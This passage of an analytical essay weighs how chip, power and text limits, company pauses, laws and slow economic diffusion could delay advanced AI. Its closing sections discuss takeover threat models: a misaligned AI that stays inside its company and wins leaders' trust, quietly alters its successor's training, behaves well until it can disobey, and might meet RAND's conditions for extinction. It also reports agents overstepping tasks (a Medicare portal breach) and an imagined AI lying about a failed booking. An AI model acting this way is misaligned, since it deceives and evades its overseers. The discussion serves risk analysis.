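Some of the recent growth in AI computing came from taking chips and factories away from other uses. A company's computing power can grow faster than the world total only while its share of the world's AI chips rises, and that share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which two companies start with a combined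 share of 20%, which grows by a third each year. Their share reaches 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their computing power can grow hardly any faster than the chip industry.

The supply of AI chips has had a one-time boost from existing factories. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, these factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calculates that the supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. It cites a forecast that AI will take most of the world's memory-chip production in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Giving AI the rest of the 2027 production would increase its memory-chip supply by only 45%. The conventional view, according to Second Thoughts, is that AI will use most of the world's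 advanced chip-making capacity by 2030. Further growth would then need new or better factories, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade takes about two years. Most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, so a war there could cut off supply at any time.

The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than it did at the start of the boom. New AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

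Budgets could also slow AI development. Companies that used to spend a fraction of their cash on AI infrastructure could increase that fraction quickly, but several now spend all of it. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading AI companies can't take a larger share of existing chips, quadrupling their computing power each year would require the world's AI spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's output. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

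### Electricity and text

Electricity may start to limit AI later than chips do. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and developers have built some of the largest sites in under two years. Bigger sites can take longer, and Epoch AI gives Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, a lead time of four to five years. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, but that is only 3% of its budget.

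The strain grows quickly if the trend continues. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and its capacity then grows 2.5-fold a year, the company would need 75 gigawatts by the end of 2029. That is well over twice what all the world's AI drew in mid-2026, which was about as much power as New York state uses. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concluded that power, chips, data and investment could all keep growing on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of an earlier slowdown.

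Text written by people is the one input that hardly grows, because a year's new books and articles add little to everything written before. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of words, or pieces of words, it reads. Developers usually get the most from their chips by increasing N and D together, so the text they need grows with the square root of C. Training computation has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means that the need for text more than doubles every year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations and that a data centre due in 2026 could support a training run of 4 × 10^27. That is 200 times the computation and would call for about 14 times the text.

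A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that the supply of text could become a problem at 2026 levels of computation and probably a serious one at 2028–2030 levels. The commenter acknowledges that this prediction relies on older public research, most of which assumed unlimited data, and that a few years of searching might turn up ways around the problem. Anthropic may not have reached the limit yet, since by the same rule a model trained with 10^26 operations, more than most of its 2026 models took, would need only a little more than twice as much text as GPT-4. Developers can also generate large numbers of problems with checkable answers and train models on them.

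### From a shortage to a delay

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because old chips keep running and new ones get about 30% more cost-effective each year. If spending levelled off after several years in which the amount of computing power added each year grew 2.5-fold annually, the world's total would still grow by about 80%, 57% and 47% in the next three years, an average of about 60% a year.

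Suppose growth in computing power slows to 1.6-fold a year from the start of 2029. Before then, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, the rates in Thomas Kwa's simple timelines model. Combined progress is then log₁₀(2.6 × 5), or 1.11, factors of ten a year before the slowdown and log₁₀(1.6 × 5), or 0.90, after it. The lower row of the table also halves the speed of software progress, in case researchers can't find better algorithms without more chips for experiments.

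| After spending levels off in 2029 | A milestone otherwise due at the end of 2030 | A milestone otherwise due at the end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Software improves as fast as before | Mid-2031 | Spring 2041 |
| Software improves half as fast | Start of 2033 | Early 2049 |

A slowdown in 2029 would not affect forecasts that put the milestone earlier, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's for an Automated Coder, but it would greatly affect the later half of most people's timelines. It could delay a milestone expected near the end of a five-year window by six months or two years, depending on how much progress researchers can make without extra computing power.

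### Pauses, laws and a proposed ban

Companies and governments can also slow AI down on purpose. OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, for less than four weeks in total. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

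The new rules that OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) may cause more delay in the long run. They include one review before staff can use a model outside research and another before its release. If each review took two weeks, every new model would reach the public four weeks later.

A pause at one company can delay AGI by at most that company's lead over its rivals. Second Thoughts judged the race between OpenAI and Anthropic too close to call in spring 2026, so OpenAI's pauses probably delayed the first AGI by less than they delayed OpenAI.

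State laws have caused no obvious delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. A first violation can cost a company up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is small relative to Anthropic's current earnings, which reach $1 million about every eight minutes. The Illinois law goes furthest and will require independent audits every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An audit might take weeks of staff time, but development can continue during it.

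The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development in the United States and outlaw superintelligence, along with any system that has certain "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

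An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Second Thoughts puts them about eight months behind, but a ban could delay AI by longer than that, because Chinese companies have much less computing power. One of Huawei's AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Second Thoughts also argues that Chinese companies rely on American models for training data and for ideas about what to work on, so progress in China might slow as well. If Congress passed the ban and enforced it, the delay could plausibly last years. The delay would be shorter than the ban if companies kept installing chips in the meantime, because they could restart with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

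The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). On 5 December the two companies issued a joint statement about weaknesses their models had found in the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had restricted access to the findings and did not announce a pause. A pause in cryptography research would do little to delay AGI, but the episode is a sign that security officials can put pressure on AI companies without waiting for a new law.

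### Why companies keep going

Companies that worry about AI have strong reasons not to slow down alone. A company that stops loses customers and staff to its rivals, and the world is hardly safer if those rivals carry on. Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Shareholders add to the pressure. Cai and Sriram describe investors who worry that technology companies are overspending on AI, but also that a company that spends too little will fall behind.

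Competition is a strong reason to expect little from voluntary pauses, because a company that pauses alone could fall behind its rivals. It is a weaker reason to expect little from laws, because a government can make every company stop at once. However, governments also worry about falling behind one another.

Falling costs make it easier to work around a shortage. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. But these savings apply to abilities that AI already has. Second Thoughts quotes Anton Leicht as observing that the most advanced capabilities have been getting more expensive for years, and a company building the first AGI has to pay for those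 capabilities. Efficiency gains do more to weaken a legal limit on training computation, because developers can train more capable models each year without exceeding it.

### Would accidents bring stronger action in time?

Visible accidents might persuade governments to do more, and several occurred in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that by November the country was planning tougher rules. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The strongest response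 so far, which lasted 11 days, came from OpenAI rather than a government.

None of this shows how governments would react to an accident that killed many people. Public anger and the willingness to accept economic losses could both be much greater. But legislation is slow even when there is agreement. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026, and the first audits are due in 2028, at least 17 months later. A law on that schedule could still matter if the accident came early and takeoff lasted several years, but only emergency orders would come in time in a takeoff as short as the one in *AI 2027*.

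The accident also has to happen before any system is strong enough to defeat humans. A misaligned system that understood its position would have a reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. And people can ignore a warning, as the committee does in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*.

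## How quickly do new AI abilities spread through the economy?

Even if nothing slows the laboratories down, other organisations still have to put their AI to work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that this takes so long that AI's large effects on the economy will arrive over decades. They published the essay in April 2025, twelve days after *AI 2027*. They call a technology "normal" even if it is as important as electricity or the internet, and they think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

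Their argument depends on separating the invention of an AI method from its diffusion, meaning its spread through organisations and daily use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
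| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | The gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Suppose that inventing a method takes two years, turning it into a reliable product takes four, and changing the organisations that use it takes 14. If AI automated research so completely that invention took no time, the total would fall only from 20 years to 18. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore say that neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing new model should change how much anyone believes their view. That is right only if better AI does little to shorten the later stages.

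### What slows adoption down

Organisations are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes hurt people. Kapoor and Narayanan helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical formulas, and none used a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Safety may not be the only reason, because newer methods often predict little better than old ones when they have only a few facts about each person.

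A model from Epic, a hospital software company, shows why caution makes sense. It predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already recognized.

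Caution also slows learning. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of games against itself to play chess better than any person, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar cycle, in which better software can handle harder roads, which provide better data. That cycle has taken more than two decades because developers could expand the driving at each stage only as far as was safe. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two separate delays in this argument: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the bugs.

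Much of what an organisation knows has never been written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading and has to learn it on the job. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this learning to happen separately in each industry and sometimes in each company. Privacy makes it harder to share the lessons. A hospital, for example, may have no legal right to send its patients' records to an AI company.

Liability and regulation can slow the adoption of even a tool that works. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice can still face a malpractice claim, and professional codes and medical device rules also apply. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from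 11% in 2023. Some institutions hardly change at all. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though the problems caused by not modernising it are now obvious.

### How factories took up electricity

Kapoor and Narayanan's main historical example is the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, and companies began installing electric motors that decade. The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures reached 50% roughly two decades later.

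Even then, most of the benefit was still to come. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year.

The delay came largely from factory design. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, explains that manufacturers had built their factories around large central engines that drove the machines through belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved little. In the 1920s factories began to give each machine its own motor, which let them use lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, quotes David's point that people had to work out the details in many kinds of factory, and that doing so trained a generation of architects and engineers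 in the new approach.

In Krugman's *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson puts the gap between the first motors and the big gains at 30 to 40 years. But Krugman gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which did not depend on radical new technology, and to the information technology boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until everyone has them, from ones like the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects last longer.

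Manufacturers had to put up new buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, but a company can install new software in a week. Delays in adopting AI are more likely to come from contracts, habits and deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. On some narrow tasks, that took only a year. In 2017, researchers at Stanford reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

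But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. He suggests this is because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. He doesn't think it's because of any particular ability at which radiologists still outperform AI.

A program that finds pneumonia can't necessarily find a fracture, and neither skill is enough to decide which scan a patient needs, discuss the result with a surgeon or take legal responsibility for the report. Cheaper readings can also increase demand for scans. Suppose reading images takes 40% of a radiologist's time, and AI halves that. Each patient then takes 20% less of the radiologist's time. If doctors respond by ordering 25% more scans, hospitals need the same number of radiologists as before.

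Hinton mistakenly treated reading images as a radiologist's whole job. His error is good evidence against predicting job losses from an AI's test scores. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because AGI could also choose the scan and talk to the surgeon. The remaining obstacles would be the law, hands-on procedures and patients' trust.

### Medicine in 2026

Recent medical AI can do much more of a doctor's job. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI describes a study it published in *Science* on 22 October. Its system MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

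On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

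AI can beat physicians at some of the hardest diagnoses in medicine, while a state that is unusually open to AI is having it start with acne. This contrast fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument well. There are good reasons for the caution, since mistakes on simulated patients harm no one, and Epic's sepsis model also did well until it was used on real patients.

But Utah relaxes its supervision once the AI has treated a set number of patients, however quickly it gets there. If the AI treated 20 people a day, it would finish the first stage in five days and the second in under a month. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A regulator that accepts evidence this quickly could extend AI prescribing to one condition after another within a few years, although it would probably move more slowly where a mistake could kill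 someone.

### Users, hours and output

More than a billion people now use AI, which shows how widely available it is, but that count includes people who ask it only one question a month. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to AI making each hour of use 25% more productive.

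Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. GPT-5 then greatly increased their use by switching to them automatically. Low use was therefore partly a product design problem, which OpenAI could fix much faster than users would have changed their habits.

How long AI takes to spread through the economy depends on how fast its share of working hours grows. If that share followed the same S-shaped curve as electric motors in factories, it would go from 3.5% in August 2024 to half of all hours in early 2047. If it started from 0.5% instead, it would reach half in 2060. If the ratio of hours with AI to hours without it doubled every year, AI would reach half of all hours in 2029 from the higher starting share and in 2032 from the lower one.

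Growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has sped up. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Brynjolfsson's estimate, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025. The average over the past decade was 1.4% a year. The 2025 rate is fast but not extraordinary, since ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) gives an average of 2.3% a year for the six decades up to 2007.

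Brynjolfsson attributes the acceleration to AI. In his theory of the productivity J-curve, measured productivity falls while companies retrain staff and reorganise around a new technology, then rises once those changes produce results. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that he thinks the economy is entering this later "harvest phase".

AI use is unlikely to explain most of the increase. Smith (2026), in *Something feels weird about this economy*, finds that productivity growth has been high since late 2023, when people were using AI for even fewer hours than in August 2024. The biggest swing in productivity growth has been in manufacturing, not office work. Businesses have also been running their machines for more hours a day. AI may still explain part of the increase, because building valuable data centres adds to measured output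 even if nobody works faster by using them.

Economists disagree about how much that construction adds. GDP excludes imports, and Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Obama, estimates that about 75% of data-centre investment goes on imports, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. So a $10 billion data centre would directly add only about $2.5 billion to GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), Furman estimates that the building boom has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% if he includes the effect of rising share prices. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". IBTimes UK reports that in a discussion on 12 November he put the boom's contribution to growth at 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

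Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Goldman Sachs economists put the contribution at "basically zero" in The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. The AI boom has had a clearer effect on prices. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a New York Fed blog, reports that demand from AI companies has been raising costs for two years, so consumers are now paying more for electronics.

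Revenue is better evidence that AI is spreading quickly, because businesses seldom keep spending more on something they don't use. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nothing in the history of factory electrification suggests that a supplier's sales should grow that fast. Yet $17 billion a quarter is only about 0.2% of US GDP, even if all of it came from American customers. AI could be spreading much faster than electricity did and still be too small a part of the economy to show up clearly in national statistics.

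Slow diffusion would also affect the laboratories, which need sales to pay for their chips. The economist Jared Bernstein estimates, according to IBTimes UK, that the industry takes in just under $300 billion a year and would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its investment. If customers took decades to increase their spending that much, investors would probably stop funding the build-out long before then.

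### Could AI do the work of adoption itself?

People still do much of the work needed to fit AI into a business. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. But a sufficiently capable AI could take over that work. It could interview staff to learn the company's unwritten rules, write the software that connects it to the company's records, and test a new way of organising the work before anyone relied on it. AI could also spread without every old company changing, because new companies can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from the old ones.

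AI can already do some of this. In May 2026, Google said that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still accepted the experiment as part of the "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

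Other barriers would remain even if AI did all the integration. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of medical research, where no AI can fully replace a scientist unless society allows it to run large experiments on people. They also find that AI tends to speed up steps that were not causing the delay. If a permit takes a year, an AI that writes the application in a minute instead of a week saves only a week. This argument is strongest where the law requires people to be involved, and much weaker in software, where a company can usually adopt a new tool without permission.

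In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with slow diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in their newsletter that much of the evidence for rapid adoption confuses access with use. One popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, but leaves out the following year, in which it apparently grew only to 200 million. They also say that Alexander treats self-improving AI as a central issue. They do not, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

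Another critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence but rejects their conclusion. It argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They say they only want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies.

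The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about jobs but not about danger. Their May 2026 reply to him, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledges that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. Their argument that the economy will change slowly is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect a catastrophe to be slow.

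### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk and grew out of a workshop where people from both sides tried and failed to find strongly held disagreements about the near future.

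Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect this, because they think such a system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median forecasts for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

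Some of their shared expectations for the rest of the decade have proved more accurate than others. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, perhaps even on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on that test in November 2026, at the early end of that forecast, using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. They also expected that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Only six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged evidence against that.

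All five expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that expectation look doubtful, at least for mathematics, though Claude worked on the proof with a mathematician.

Their caution about reliability looks better. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. They imagined an AI that got lost in the site's menus, failed to book the flight and then lied about it. They also thought AI might still be unfit for settings that demand very high assurance. In February 2026, the Berkman Klein Center announced a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others call for developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. OpenAI's coding agents still fail more than half of the research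 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and an assistant with that record would need constant checking.

According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents that can program for a day come close to that for software engineers, but they are not yet reliable assistants for everyone else.

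The two sides still disagree about how long such failures will last. The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will plausibly fix them within five years and probably within ten. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In 2025, both sides thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029. Kokotajlo, a member of the *AI 2027* team, may no longer think so, since by August 2026 his median forecast for an Automated Coder was November 2027.

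## Does a catastrophe have to wait for wide deployment?

Slow diffusion could delay the benefits of AI without delaying a catastrophe, because an AI trying to take control would not need hospitals and law firms to adopt it first. Most of the evidence for slow diffusion comes from organisations that must protect patients, satisfy regulators or retrain their staff. An AI company can use a new model internally as soon as training ends, before releasing it to customers, and will probably start it on writing code, running experiments and designing the next model. A misaligned model doing that work might alter its successor, gain control of the company's computers and win over the company's leaders while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous year's models.

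Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI will diffuse slowly, but they don't rest their case for safety on that. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can accept one without the other. On safety, they argue that people can control AI even without aligning it, and they think this control is not particularly hard. They also hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, come from deploying it rather than developing it. But a company that uses a model in its own research has already deployed it, and adoption is fastest inside the company.

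### Why a misaligned AI might stay where it is

Agent-4, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, stays inside the company that built it, whereas rogue AIs in older stories usually escape onto the internet. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained why it doesn't escape in the August 2026 interview on AXRP. The leading companies control most of the world's AI chips, so an escaped AI would have few to run on, and the AIs still inside those companies would soon overtake it. The further it spread, the more likely someone would be to notice, and people would then unite against it.

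An AI that stays with the company instead of escaping keeps its access to the chips and gains influence. The company believes the AI is aligned and finds its advice better than anyone else's, so within months the AI is making nearly all the strategic decisions. Officials see how much more their colleagues achieve with it and feel pressure to use it too. Lifland thinks escape makes the most sense for an AI that can't pass its goals on to its successor, since the company would soon replace it.

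This route still requires deployment, but only among the executives, officials and military officers who make the most important decisions. That is far quicker than deploying AI in every hospital, but it still takes time. Lifland expects governments to adopt AI later than companies do, and if a government took three years to do so, most of a five-year window would have passed.

The route also works best when one company is well ahead. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, pointed out that if three companies were level, each one's AI might influence only a third of the government. Lifland replied that a small lead could grow quickly during a fast takeoff, because chips would be worth more to whoever had the best AI. He also suggested that several misaligned AIs might cooperate, though he was unsure of that. OpenAI and Anthropic were close in spring 2026, so it would have been harder for a single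 AI to capture a government then than it is for Agent-4 in the story.

### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI's capability, meaning what it can do in principle, from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that power has to grow with them, because people decide which accounts, machines and budgets an AI can use.

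Engineers already have ways to limit what software can do. They can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, have other programs monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a limit. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect organisations to require an AI to do minor jobs well before trusting it with major ones. The two give the example of a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, the owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

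That screening works well against an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but much less well against one that understands them and behaves until it has enough power to disobey. Kapoor and Narayanan regard such deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internals, and that better AI helps to detect deception as well as to carry it out.

They also expect the market to reward caution, as it has with self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But a car crash is easy to see and to trace to a company. If an AI quietly altered the training of its successor, the company might keep making money for years without discovering a fault.

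Kapoor and Narayanan also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. They note that tests of AI persuasion typically ask subjects to give up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. They may be right, but Lifland's route hardly requires that kind of persuasion. An executive who follows an AI's excellent advice for a year is acting in what looks like their own interest, and the AI may be running the company by the end of that year.

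Kapoor and Narayanan come close to describing this process. They warn that if people must approve everything an AI does, they will often end up approving its actions without checking them, or lose out to competitors who take more risks. They think auditing and monitoring can avoid this. Their essay leaves military AI out of its analysis, so it is hard to judge from it whether these measures would work in the most critical settings. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, control of the armed forces is a large part of how the AIs win. The distinction between capability and power therefore shows that a catastrophe needs more than a clever system, but it gives less reason to think that an AI would need more than five years to acquire the power it lacks.

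### Intelligence without experience

A superintelligence might also be too inexperienced to use its power well. In July 2026, Toby Ord compared it to an extraordinarily bright new university graduate. It might have more potential than any human candidate in politics, finance or journalism, but it would be applying for entry-level jobs. Nobody would appoint even the most gifted 21-year-old as chief executive of Apple, because the job takes knowledge of the company's culture, relationships built over years, and the trust of colleagues.

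Ord puts the lag between superintelligence and senior-level competence at six months to 20 years, depending on the job. AI could shorten the lag by running many copies that share what they learn. A thousand copies working in a thousand offices would gain a thousand years of office experience in one year. But they would have lived through only one year of elections, recessions and scandals, however many copies there were.

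How far this delays a takeover depends on which jobs the takeover requires. An AI that works at an AI company gets plenty of experience in programming, security and AI research, and deals daily with the people it would have to deceive. Its lag in those areas might be close to the six-month end of the range. It would have much less experience of commanding armies or holding a country together. Most people who seize power in a coup are doing it for the first time, but they have usually spent their careers in the army they use. The argument for a delay is weaker if the AI can leave decisions about a country to experienced officials who trust it, and stronger if the AI has to manage an unfamiliar crisis correctly at the first attempt.

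### What killing everyone would take

Extinction is a much harder goal than control. In 2025, the American research organisation RAND studied whether AI could cause human extinction. The study's lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it by asking how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

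They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Some people would probably survive even a cataclysmic nuclear war. They could not rule out extinction through disease or climate change, though either would be immensely difficult and neither could happen by accident. Much of the difficulty comes from the size of the human population. An event that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the researchers thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

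According to Scientific American, an AI would have to meet four conditions to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going without people to support it. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

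In 2026, AI agents caused unintended effects outside their developers' systems. For example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Such incidents are weak evidence about extinction, because their direct effects were minor and overstepping a task doesn't show that an agent wants to exterminate people or could survive without them.

The RAND team's last requirement, that the AI be able to keep running without people, has the most bearing on a five-year forecast. People make the chips an AI runs on, maintain the buildings that house them, and operate the power stations that supply the electricity. If an AI killed everyone before it had replacements for them, it would soon stop working. To replace them, it would need robots and factories that could make more robots.

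### An industrial explosion

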